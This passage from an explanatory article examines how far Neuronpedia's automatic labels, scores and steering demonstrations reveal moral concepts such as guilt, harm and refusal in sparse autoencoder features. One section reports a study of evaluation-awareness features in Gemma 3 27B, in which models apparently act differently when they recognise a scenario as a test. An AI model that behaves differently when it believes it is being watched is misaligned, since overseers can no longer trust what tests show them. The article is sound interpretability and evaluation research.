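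Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. The smaller model and SAEs may explain much of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in small SAEs. The unstable features mostly concerned the form of words. The term "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of their labels, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features, whose labels more often described phrases and groups of related meanings. A feature for the idea of harm may therefore be more likely to reappear than one for the letters "harm", although neither team tested moral features separately.

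Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different SAEs covered much the same region of the model's activity. Two SAEs can divide up that region differently, so one may put the model's information about harm into a single feature while another spreads it over several.

Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope. Similar "evil" features at layers 15, 16 and 17 are therefore not independent evidence that training with a different seed would produce one too.

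### The precision and recall of a label search

Precision and recall can also measure the search itself, by counting features instead of tokens. Imagine an SAE with 16,384 features, of which 40 respond to the idea of harm in thorough tests. A label search for "harm" returns 25 features, and 15 of them are among the 40:

- Precision = 15 / 25 = 60 per cent
- Recall = 15 / 40 = 37.5 per cent

The ten wrong results might be features that respond to the word rather than the concept, or they might have mistaken labels. The 25 features that the search missed might have labels such as "emergency medicine" or "crime reports". If the visitor reads the first 100 results and finds 28 of the 40, recall rises to 70 per cent and precision falls to 28 per cent.

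Real visitors can measure precision by testing each result, but they can't calculate recall because they don't know that there are 40 relevant features in total. Testing a random sample of the remaining features is an inefficient way to estimate recall. The first search leaves 25 relevant features among 16,359, so a random sample of 500 would contain none of them nearly half the time. Running text searches on many harmful scenes and testing the features that come up repeatedly would be more efficient. Because a label search can miss relevant features, an unsuccessful one is weak evidence that an SAE has no feature for a concept.

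### Newer kinds of search

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) replace the list of search results with a map. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, they argue that a query shows people only what is close to something they already thought to ask about. Their Concept Explorer arranges 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model, by the similarity of their labels, and users open broad groups to see finer ones. The map that Hussein and colleagues made for Gemma Scope also has a search box, but Marcílio-Jr and Eler say that single-level maps become cluttered. A layered map could lead someone interested in harm to features for neglect or humiliation that they hadn't thought to search for. But the paper's examples concern punctuation and code, and a feature with a wrong label will still end up in the wrong part of the map.

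Other methods start from texts. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) describes a search that uses two sets of texts, closely matched except for the concept of interest. The search keeps features that activate on a much larger share of the texts in one set than in the other. This automates the comparison between poison and sugar, and with enough pairs of texts it should remove most features for tea. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) also starts from a named concept, but in a model that generates images.

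The agents that Tan and colleagues tested combined text search with repeated checks. The researchers scored how well each feature separated the concept from everything else, using eight texts about the concept, eight easily confused with it and four unrelated ones. A score of 100 means every text about the concept activated the feature more strongly than any of the others did, and 0 means the feature did no better than chance. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 92.91, while reference features chosen with Neuronpedia and expert checks scored 98.92. The comparison favours the reference features because the researchers had used the same texts to check most of them. In an average search, Kimi K3 wrote about 39 texts and directly tested 32 features, probably far more work than most visitors do before sharing a link.

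The concepts included cats, Turkish, tax filing and weather forecasts, but no moral concepts. People can easily agree on what counts as an example of these. To build the same test for harm, researchers would first have to decide whether texts about a surgeon's incision or a deserved punishment count as positive examples.

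## How accurate are the automatic labels?

A label search is only as reliable as the labels, and language models wrote almost all of them. The labels do carry information. In tests, a model predicts a feature's activity far better when it reads that feature's own label than when it reads another feature's label. But three specialists who reviewed the labels for one Gemma 2 9B SAE rated only about half of its features "well explained". These results are for labels in general, because none of the studies tested moral labels separately.

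### What the labelling model sees

Most feature pages show which method produced each label. The methods differ in the evidence the labelling model receives and the kind of answer it is prompted to give.

| Method | Evidence | Answer requested |
|---|---|---|
| oai_token-act-pair | Texts split into tokens, with the feature's activity on each one | A description of what the feature responds to |
| np_max-act | The most strongly activating tokens, with 24 tokens of text around each | A few words at most |
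| np_max-act-logits | The same, plus the tokens that come next and the top ten promoted words | A few words, or "say" and the predicted token |
| np_acts-logits-general | The same as np_max-act-logits | 3 to 20 words, with less guidance on how to find them |

The oldest method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The method puts each token on its own line, followed by the neuron's activity from 0 to 10, which makes the text hard to read. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, got higher-scoring neuron descriptions when they kept the text whole and marked the words that activated the neuron most.

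OpenAI's method also leaves out the promoted words. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) shows how this can make labels worse, using features from transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. With the old method, one feature in Gemma 2 2B was labelled as a mixture of locations, political words and code. With np_max-act-logits, the label was "cities", because the promoted words were all cities. Another feature was active just before the number 8. Its label was "citation numbers" with the old method, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and "say 8" with the new one.

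Lin expected the newer methods to do worse on subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, but had not yet found a case. Their labels can also be too short to be useful. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* lists "office", "future" and "cute" among the method's recent labels. If the label were "guilt", a visitor couldn't tell whether the feature responds to the word or to the idea.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used np_acts-logits-general to label a feature of Gemma 3 27B, it returned its working notes instead of an answer, and Neuronpedia published the notes as the label. The notes repeat the instructions, which are to use 3 to 20 words, be specific, and avoid listing tokens or writing "concepts related to". The feature's strongest tokens included "Lookout", "something", "locked", "time" and "DIAG". Gemini tried several explanations, rejected one as too abstract and stopped before reaching an answer.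 Neuronpedia has at least one other label of this kind. A short, plausible label for a feature with no clear pattern is much harder to spot than these failures, which are obvious to anyone who opens the page.

### Guilt, refusal and harm

Feature 118504 is in a 131,072-feature SAE for layer 9 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. On its Neuronpedia page, GPT-4o mini labels it "references to the concept of guilt" and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labels it "guilt phase". In an American death-penalty trial, the guilt phase is when the jury decides whether the defendant committed the crime. If Gemini's label is right, the feature should not activate on a sentence about a father who feels guilty about a missed birthday.

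The promoted words fit the broader label better. "Guilt" ranks first, with a score of 1.91, followed by variants of "guilt" and "guilty", and "culpa", a word for guilt in Spanish and several other languages. "Phase" isn't in the top ten. The narrower label may result from the method, which lists the tokens that come right after the strongest ones. The page's example texts are from the Pile, which contains many American court opinions. If the strongest examples came from those, the list given to Gemini may have included "phase" many times.

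GPT-4o mini used OpenAI's method, so the two labels differ in both the labelling model and the method. But different models can also produce different labels with the same method. For one feature at layer 6 of Gemma 2B, Neuronpedia shows three labels made with OpenAI's method. GPT-4o mini's label is about economic agreements, while the labels from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are about places. Neuronpedia also shows differing labels for a neuron in GPT-2 small. GPT-4 Turbo's label is about the names of people or places, while GPT-5's is about a particular basketball player and strings of repeated numerals.

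The labels for feature 91636 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct differ even more. One is "Answers/comments". The other is long and describes a refusal feature that is active both on unethical requests and on the words a model uses to decline them, such as "cannot" and "illegal". A visitor who searches for "refusal" could find this feature through the second label and miss the first.

The promoted words on the feature's Neuronpedia page support neither label. They include the Russian word for "and", ".GetText", "rallying" and "=None", all with scores of 0.06 or 0.07. Scores from different models aren't strictly comparable, but such varied words with nearly equal scores suggest that the feature doesn't directly promote any particular kind of word. It could still affect refusals through later layers.

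The long label also combines harmful requests with refusals, which a visitor should test separately. A feature that is active on "How do I forge a prescription?" before the model has replied could help to detect harmful requests. A feature that is active only on sentences like "I cannot recommend a dentist" detects the wording of a refusal. If the feature is equally active on ordinary answers, "Answers/comments" is the better label.

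Feature 787, from layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B's chat version, has only one label, "harmful deceptive malicious". Nine of its ten promoted words on Neuronpedia are about harm or danger, including "harmful" in English and Chinese and "dangerous" in English and Indonesian. The tenth is "malicious", and none of the ten is about deception.

Gemini may have taken "deceptive" from the example texts. A scam is both harmful and deceptive, so a general harm feature could be strongly active on texts about scams without representing deception. The feature is active on about 1.2 million (1.02 per cent) of the 122 million tokens from chat datasets, but Gemini based the label on a handful of the strongest cases. Someone looking for a deception feature should therefore test this one on harmless lies, such as a cover story for a surprise party, and on dangers that involve no lie, such as a gas leak.

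None of the three pages had any stored example texts, so visitors couldn't check the labels against the evidence the labelling models had used.

### Scoring by simulation

Researchers need an automatic way to check labels, because there are far too many for people to read. OpenAI's answer was simulation. A language model reads the label and predicts how active the feature will be on each token of some test texts, without seeing the real values. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity:

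r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here a is the real activity on a token, p is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means a and p rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Johnny Lin's example from the Neuronpedia game, in which "cat with a color before it" often lost to the less precise "the word 'cat'", shows where this can go wrong. Suppose the feature is active only on "cat" after a colour, and the test texts are "a blue cat slept", "the white cat ran" and "one black cat hid". The word "color" in the longer label might lead the simulating model to expect some activity on the colours too:

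| Tokens | Real activity | Prediction from "the word 'cat'" | Prediction from "cat with a color before it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue, white, black | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| cat (three times) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| the six other words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vague label scores 1.00 and the precise one 0.87. Adding a well-chosen fourth text, "my old cat purred", reverses the order. The feature is inactive on this text, but the vague label predicts 10 for "cat", while the precise one correctly predicts 0. The vague label's score falls to 0.83 and the precise one's rises to 0.88.

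Test sets rarely contain such a text. Choi and colleagues, for example, followed OpenAI and used the 20 texts that activated a neuron most strongly plus five random ones, which are unlikely to include a mention of a cat of unstated colour. Players of the game noticed the problem, and one commented on Neuronpedia that the top-scoring explanation was "accurate by overgeneralizing".

### Detection and fuzzing

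Simulation is also expensive, because it requires a prediction for every token. In July 2024, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, estimated it would cost $4,700 per million features with GPT-4o mini. They proposed two simpler tests that would cost about $125 each. In detection, the scoring model receives the label and several whole texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scoring model classifies them as right or wrong for the label.

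Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* gives the formula for the site's version of fuzzing, and the same formula works for detection:

score = (share of active cases accepted + share of inactive cases rejected) / 2

Neuronpedia's settings specify 100 texts that activate the feature, ten from each of ten levels of activity, and 100 that don't. A model that always answers yes scores 0.5.

Suppose a feature is active on "guilt" only in court reports, but its label is just "guilt". In a detection test, the scoring model matches 95 of the 100 active texts to the label. Two of the 100 random inactive texts mention guilt outside court reports, and the model wrongly matches both. The label scores (0.95 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.965, although it is far too broad. If the inactive texts were instead 100 passages about people who feel guilty, the model might wrongly match 90 of them, and the score would fall to (0.95 +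 0.10) / 2 = 0.525.

EleutherAI's researchers recognised that random texts are a poor test of whether a label is too broad. They tried taking the inactive texts from features with similar directions, but left the results in an appendix because the method didn't properly account for features that are often active together. They also asked a language model to write ten texts for each of 300 labels, to match the label's description. For a significant fraction of the labels, the new texts didn't activate the feature. Visitors do something similar with the test box on a feature page, and this can reveal a condition missing from the label, such as "only in court reports".

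EleutherAI's researchers found that labels based only on the examples that activate a feature most strongly were too narrow and scored lower than labels based on examples from the whole range of activation. Neuronpedia's own methods all use the strongest examples, so their labels may describe weaker activations poorly.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) developed this work into an open-source system for labelling and scoring, and tested it on a range of SAEs for two open models. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applies the same tests to its own SAEs and reports median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, similar to those in the 2024 paper. A typical label is clearly better than guessing but well short of perfect, even when the inactive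 texts are easy to tell from the active ones.

### How far to trust a score

Most visitors looking for a moral feature won't find a score for its label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found stored fuzzing results for 12 of the first 1,200 features of a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Chen found stored results on a large scale for only one SAE, an older one for GPT-2 small.

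Even those scores are weak evidence of the labels' accuracy. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 random GPT-2 features. Neuronpedia had cut most of the active texts to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so the peak was on the ninth token in 91 per cent of them. In the inactive texts, the ninth token was almost never marked. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the label, scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

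Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. But a rule based only on the number of marks, which doesn't depend on their reconstructed positions, scored almost as well, at 0.969. The language models showed little sign of using the marks' positions as a shortcut, although only 16 texts per model could have revealed it. Whether or not they used it, a high score can't show that a label is good, because the test can be passed without the label.

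Chen then ran a simulation test on 49 of the features, using natural text in which the peak could be anywhere. Jev, a commercial model, reached a correlation of 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. The difference is good evidence that the labels contain information about the features. The correlation is still modest, though part of the shortfall may be due to Jev rather than the labels.

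A score for a single feature is also unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features at a time in Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, and changed one part of the procedure in each experiment. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

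When researchers drew a new random sample of example texts, the reliability of simulation scores was about zero in both models. Detection scores were only slightly more reliable, at 0.18 in Pythia and 0.07 in Apertus. For every test except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring features on one sample overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores stayed fairly steady, so they may be useful for describing a whole SAE, but a slightly higher score isn't a good reason for a visitor to prefer one guilt feature to another.

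The stored scores that Chen examined come from fuzzing, a test whose results appear to depend partly on how a label is worded. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased the labels, fuzzing's reliability was only 0.24 and 0.27, compared with 0.82 and 0.93 for detection.

Chen also cites a more basic objection from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026), who found that SAEs can score well on these tests even when the underlying model has random parameters. Such a model has learnt nothing, but each token still enters it as a distinct vector. An SAE could therefore contain a feature that is active on "guilt", and the label "the word 'guilt'" would be accurate. A high score shows that a label predicts when a feature is active, but it doesn't show that the model has learnt a moral concept.

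A low score is also ambiguous. Paulo and Belrose (*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, 2026) point out that scores on these tests depend on both the quality of the label and how interpretable the feature is. A feature may score badly because the labelling model missed a clear pattern, or because there was no pattern to find.

### Comparisons with people

In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4's explanations of neurons were worse than humans' explanations. A year later, Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce reported the opposite for 100 random neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Descriptions from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini averaged 0.61 in a simulation test, while a human expert's averaged 0.55. The automatic description scored higher for 75 of the neurons.

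The comparison favoured the automatic labels in several ways. GPT-4o mini produced 25 descriptions per neuron and the researchers kept the best, whereas the expert wrote about three. They had also trained the simulating model on descriptions from a similar system. With an ordinary Llama model as the simulator, the gap narrowed to 0.38 against 0.34. The expert was also one of the study's authors, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well other people would do. It suggests that replacing automatic labels with human ones would not by itself raise scores, at least for neurons. The human descriptions may still have been truer in ways the test can't measure, as in the cat example.

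In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to judge automatic labels directly. The features came from an SAE with 16,384 features for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the researchers saw three labels and example texts from across its range of activity. Two labels came from Neuronpedia, written by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the third. The researchers decided whether the labels fitted and, if not, whether the labelling models had missed a pattern or the feature had none.

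Each researcher reached a final verdict on only 85 to 106 features in about two hours. A classifier then extended each person's verdicts to the rest of the SAE. By this estimate, 45 to 51 per cent of the features were well explained. Nearly all the others, 43 to 46 per cent of the total, had no coherent pattern, so a better labelling model wouldn't have helped. A moral label on such a feature describes a few examples and little else.

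These percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the verdicts with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had judged with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers' own verdicts had F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The reference set contained many unusually difficult features, so the classifier may have done better on other features.

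Human judgement was also fallible. One researcher read the suggested meaning "missing" for feature 10361, found few matches in the texts and rejected the labels. The researcher then looked more closely, noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict. Automatic scores were more lenient towards features with no coherent pattern. When Kim and colleagues used fixed score thresholds instead of human judgement, 58 per cent of these features passed as well explained.

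*C²R* (2026) reports much closer agreement between people and models, but on a different task. GPT-5-mini read labels and predicted which new texts would activate the features, and its answers matched those of human annotators 97.3 per cent of the time. This supports using a language model to apply a label, but doesn't show that the label is right. If a feature labelled "guilt" were active only in court reports, a person and a model would both wrongly expect it to be active on a memoir about a divorce.

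### What a feature does to the output

Most of these tests measure only whether a label predicts which texts activate a feature. Chen cites Huang, Geiger and colleagues' *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) for the finding that an explanation can have a high simulation score and still miss a neuron's causal role.

SAE features have the same problem. EleutherAI's researchers describe a feature in a Pythia model that was active on assorted function words and punctuation, with no apparent pattern. It promoted "her", "she", "herself" and similar pronouns. Llama 3 70B could not explain the feature until it was given the promoted words, and then it correctly revised its label.

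In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared two labels for each of 100 Gemma Scope features, one based on the texts that activate the feature and the other on the words it promotes. Human evaluators judged the two labels similar in only 41 per cent of cases. Combining them gave a broader description in 23 per cent of cases and a more accurate one in another 23 per cent. The sample included only labels that had passed tests of both input and output, so it doesn't show how often either kind of label fails altogether.

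For the guilt feature, both kinds of evidence point to guilt, and the dispute is over how much the label covers. For feature 91636, the promoted words don't support the refusal explanation, so the feature's effect on refusals is unknown even if the explanation correctly describes the texts. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues proposed a test for such cases, called intervention scoring, which changes a feature's strength and checks whether the effect on the model's output is interpretable. They found that it could account for features the other tests had missed.

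## What does a steering demonstration show?

Neuronpedia visitors can run a simple version of this test. They strengthen a feature, send the model a message and compare the reply with the unchanged model's. If the replies differ, adding the feature's direction changed that reply, which is evidence of cause and effect that labels and promoted words can't supply. But the label may still be wrong, and another direction might have changed the reply just as much. Controlled studies found that some SAE features steer models well, but features taken at random with their Neuronpedia labels mostly steer poorly.

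### The formula and the interface

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activity at one layer:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the activity on a token, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength. The later layers receive h′ as input instead of h. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, d has length one, so α is the length of the added vector.

Neuronpedia's guide, *Steering*, explains that a positive strength adds the feature and a negative one removes it. "Removes" is imprecise, because the formula subtracts the same amount whether or not the feature is active. If a guilt feature is already off on a token, a strength of −50 still pushes the activity into a state that the model may never reach on ordinary text.

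To steer a model, a visitor finds features by label or index and sets the strength of each with a slider. The default model's reply appears on the left and the steered model's on the right, and a button saves the chat as a link. Other settings control the length of the reply, the temperature (how random the choice of words is) and the seed. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Another setting multiplies all the strengths. In the guide's example, feature 3124 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B has a strength of 38.5 and the multiplier is 4, so their product, α, is 154.

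Reusing a seed lets someone else reproduce a reply, but it doesn't isolate the feature's effect on each word. Once the steered model produces a different token, the rest of its reply continues from different text, so a single changed word can lead to a long and striking difference between the two columns.

### Too weak and too strong

A small α may leave the reply unchanged because the added vector is short compared with h. If h has a length of 100 and d is at right angles to it, an α of 5 turns h by only about three degrees. At temperature 0, the reply changes only if this turn makes a different token the most likely at some point.

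At a strength of 200, the added vector is twice as long as h. Later layers rescale their input to a standard length, so everything in h, including the question and the grammar of the sentence, shrinks to about 45 per cent of its former size. Steering also promotes the same words at every step. For example, when Arad and colleagues steered too strongly with a hair feature, the model wrote "hair hair hair".

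There may be no intermediate steering strength that brings out a feature's concept and keeps the text coherent. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026) steered a "dog" feature from Gemma Scope while the model completed the words "I wish". At half the reference strength, the model wrote about the value of every person and then drifted into "yappy bark". At the reference strength, it wrote about dog toys, with stray Japanese characters mixed in. At double the strength, it wrote a string of dog-training words and broken fragments.

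### Murder intent in Gemma 3 27B

A March 2026 LessWrong post describes one of the more careful informal demonstrations. It involved searching Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 27B's features for the personal intent to murder and for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that a situation is a test.

The search started from sentences such as "I unplugged his life support". It recorded which features were active on the last token, because at "his" the next word could still be "laptop". Most of these features had nothing to do with murder. Keeping only those also active on "I silenced the witness" removed features for unplugging things. Subtracting the activity on a harmless partner sentence, "I unplugged his console", removed more. The search used ten such pairs for each concept, each in a different language, to filter out features for English or for a particular sentence structure too.

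This method is much better than searching for "murder", but it doesn't isolate intent. The harmless sentences lack a death and a victim as well as an intention to kill, so the search could return a feature for death in general. Pairs such as "I unplugged his life support" and "His life support failed" would test for intent more directly.

The author first measured the evaluation-awareness features on four attempts to talk the model into harmful behaviour. All four had the same number of tokens, and the author had ranked them by realism before looking at any feature. The features' total activity seemed to track how contrived each scenario was. That is encouraging, but a random ordering of four scenarios has a 1 in 24 chance of matching a given ranking exactly.

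When the author then turned down the evaluation-awareness features, the model behaved as the author expected it to if it took the scenario as real, and none of its replies broke down. Many more replies broke down when the author turned down the murder features, and no strength the author tried brought the murder rate close to zero without significant breakdown.

The post's text doesn't give the number of replies at each strength. It also doesn't mention steering random features at the same strength for comparison, or having the replies rated by someone who didn't know the settings. The controls it describes (the harmless sentences, the equal lengths and the ranking made in advance) mostly concern how the features were found and read.

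Garbled replies also make the murder rate hard to interpret, since they can't describe a murder. Suppose the unsteered model commits the murder in 80 of 100 replies. After steering, it does so in 40, while 50 others are garbled. The murder rate has halved, but among the 50 readable replies it is still 80 per cent.

The author attributes the breakdown to the model's size, because Llama 3.1 70B stayed more coherent in similar experiments. Size can't be the whole explanation, since steering the evaluation-awareness features in the same model caused no breakdown. The author also warns that if turning those features down changes anything besides evaluation awareness, the result shows how a different model acts, rather than how the original would act outside a test.

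### When one example fits two explanations

Steering can produce a fluent and repeatable effect that supports the wrong label. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used Neuronpedia to examine Llama Scope features in Llama 3.1 8B, including one labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". They gave the model the opening "When doing chemical experiments". The default model recommended protective glasses. With this feature steered at a coefficient of −10, the model gave advice about pouring out chemicals properly.

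The feature seems to represent the word "exposure" in any sense. It was also active on the word in a second prompt, a harmless sentence about photography, and negative steering suppressed the word there too. Someone who saw only the first prompt might conclude that the feature controls safety advice.

Some demonstrations worked better. A feature labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" was active on words such as "grief" and "sorrow". Turning it up made the model continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a sad story. Ronge and colleagues present these as examples and didn't estimate how many features work this well. They noticed that steering early layers tended to make the output chaotic, while steering late ones tended to have little effect.

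### AxBench and the reply to it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the largest early comparison of SAE steering with other methods. It used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of four Gemma Scope SAEs, two for Gemma 2 2B and two for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers steered the chat versions of both models. For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions at each of 14 steering strengths. The researchers used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result.

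A language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept (c), whether it was related to the instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply rated 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, as when a reply mentions guilt in every line but doesn't answer the question.

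On average, SAE features scored 0.165 out of 2, about what a method would get if one reply in seven scored 1.2 and the rest scored 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Difference in means, a basic steering method that needs no SAE, also did better than SAE features, scoring 0.239. It subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average activity on texts with it, and uses the result as d.

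Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept in labelled examples. This scored 0.157, slightly worse than using the feature with the matching label. So a feature that reliably detects guilt may not make a model write about guilt.

One possible explanation is Arad and colleagues' distinction between features that track the input and features that affect the output. They reran the test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with a high output score. The table combines both sets of results.

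| Method | Source | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added parameters) | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained on labelled examples) | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
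| SAE features, unfiltered | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtered SAE features scored about three times as high as the SAE features in AxBench. At layer 31, however, three-quarters of the improvement was present before filtering, which raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470. At layer 20, filtering raised it from 0.293 to 0.546. Arad and colleagues suggest that the higher unfiltered scores may come from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the model that rated the replies. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the rater and didn't rerun the other methods, so the scores for their filtered features and ReFT-r1 aren't directly comparable.

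The filtered score measures only how well SAE features steer when they are suited to steering. Even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of the features in the paper's wider Gemma 2 sample. The filtered score doesn't help a visitor who wants to steer guilt and finds that the only guilt feature has a low output score.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame the poor results of feature steering in AxBench more on the labels than on the features. They relabelled features in Gemma 2 9B by matching their activity to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For several forums, the relabelled features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still less well than prompting. When they instead used 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia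 labels, they roughly reproduced AxBench's poor result. Filtering features by output score improved steering only modestly.

Wu and colleagues anticipated part of this. They warned that Neuronpedia's labels often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this explains at least some of the poor scores. So the papers disagree less than their titles suggest. AxBench better shows what happens when someone trusts a label, and the two replies show what careful selection can achieve. All three found that prompting worked better than steering, but Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, reports an exception. Morise combined 100 Gemma Scope features to make Gemma 2 9B ask particular kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. This worked better than prompting for five of the seven kinds.

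None of these results is specific to morality, but one of Arad and colleagues' examples comes close. A Gemma 2 feature at layer 19 promotes "crime", "corruption", "violence" and "fraud", and has a fairly high output score of 0.451. When they turned the feature up, the model continued a story with a man saying, "If I commit murder, the crime will be on my conscience." Steering clearly brought crime into the text, but it didn't make the model behave criminally, and the character expects to feel guilty about murder. Demonstrations with features for deception or social bias raise the same problem, because a model can write more about a subject without changing how it acts.

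### Choosing the strength

Comparing demonstrations is difficult because a strength of 10 can mean several things:

| Source | Effect of a strength of 10 |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default method | Adds 10 times the feature's direction |
| Wu and colleagues | Adds the direction times 10 times the feature's highest recorded activity |
| Arad and colleagues | Raises the feature by 10 times the activity of the prompt's most active feature |
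| Jørgensen and Hansen | Sets the feature's activity to 10, whatever it was before |

The same steering strength can also have very different effects in different models. In GPT-2 small, Joshi and colleagues got their best results with a strength of 5. When they tried to steer Gemma 3 1B towards finance, a strength of 5 had no visible effect, and the model continued a story about driving to a funeral. At 500, it wrote about a company, an agreement and net profit. This is because active features in the Gemma SAE had an average activation of about 280, roughly 160 times the average in GPT-2.

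They therefore scaled the strength in proportion:

α for the new model = 5 × (average activity in the new model / average activity in GPT-2)

For Gemma 3 1B, the rule gives 792. A full search found that 500 worked best, but 792 achieved 97 per cent of the improvement that 500 did. Across four models, the rule achieved at least 93 per cent of the best improvement. Joshi and colleagues steered many features at once, weighting each by how specific it was to the topic, so the rule may be less accurate for a single feature's slider on Neuronpedia.

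Their measure of success was also lenient, because it mostly measured vocabulary. One setting it counted as a success, GPT-2 on finance, produced text that readers would probably call repetitive, in which fewer than 8 per cent of the pairs of neighbouring words were unique. Morise handled this problem by reporting results only from steering strengths at which the average fluency rating, over 200 test topics, stayed above a fixed threshold.

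Features in the same SAE can need different strengths too. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the strength a feature needs can be partly predicted from how close its direction is to those of other features. The rank correlation was as strong as −0.546 in the Gemma 2 models but only −0.266 in Llama 3.1 8B. These predictions could help someone choose a starting strength, but they are too weak to replace testing. If only one of two features works at a given strength, the other may still work at a different strength.

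### How selection produces convincing accidents

A visitor usually tries several features and shares the one that worked. Suppose someone tests 100 features that have nothing to do with guilt, and each has a 5 per cent chance of producing a reply that looks guilty. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

So the search will produce at least one "guilt feature" 99.4 per cent of the time, and five on average, even though none exists. Features with similar directions tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the 99.4 per cent but doesn't change the average.

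The same arithmetic applies to prompts, strengths and seeds. Trying five features at five strengths on four prompts also gives 100 chances, and a shared link to the best reply doesn't show the other 99.

If we add three features that do affect guilt, each with an 80 per cent chance of passing, on average 2.4 of them will pass along with the five irrelevant ones. A feature that passes then has only about a 32 per cent chance of being relevant. If we test the successful features again on new prompts, about 1.9 relevant features and 0.25 irrelevant ones should pass both rounds, so a feature that passes both has about an 88 per cent chance of being relevant.

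Another solution is to demand stronger evidence when there are more tests. With 100 tests, accepting only results that have a 0.05 per cent probability of occurring by chance keeps the overall risk of a false positive at about 5 per cent. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that steered stories written by OLMo, an open model, towards or away from a category called "SOCIAL". At a strength of 4, the effects in both directions looked statistically significant on their own. After correction for multiple tests, both had a p-value of 0.0549, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

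### Controls that would make a demonstration informative

Random directions are an important control because a strong push in any direction can change a reply. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the characters that models adopt, tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, using strengths typical of real features. Between 40 and 72 per cent of them, depending on the layer, had enough effect to pass the study's first filter. Some made the text "melancholic" or "soft", which a visitor hoping to find guilt could easily mistake for it. None brought out the model's assistant character, which was the study's main effect, so the control supported that finding.

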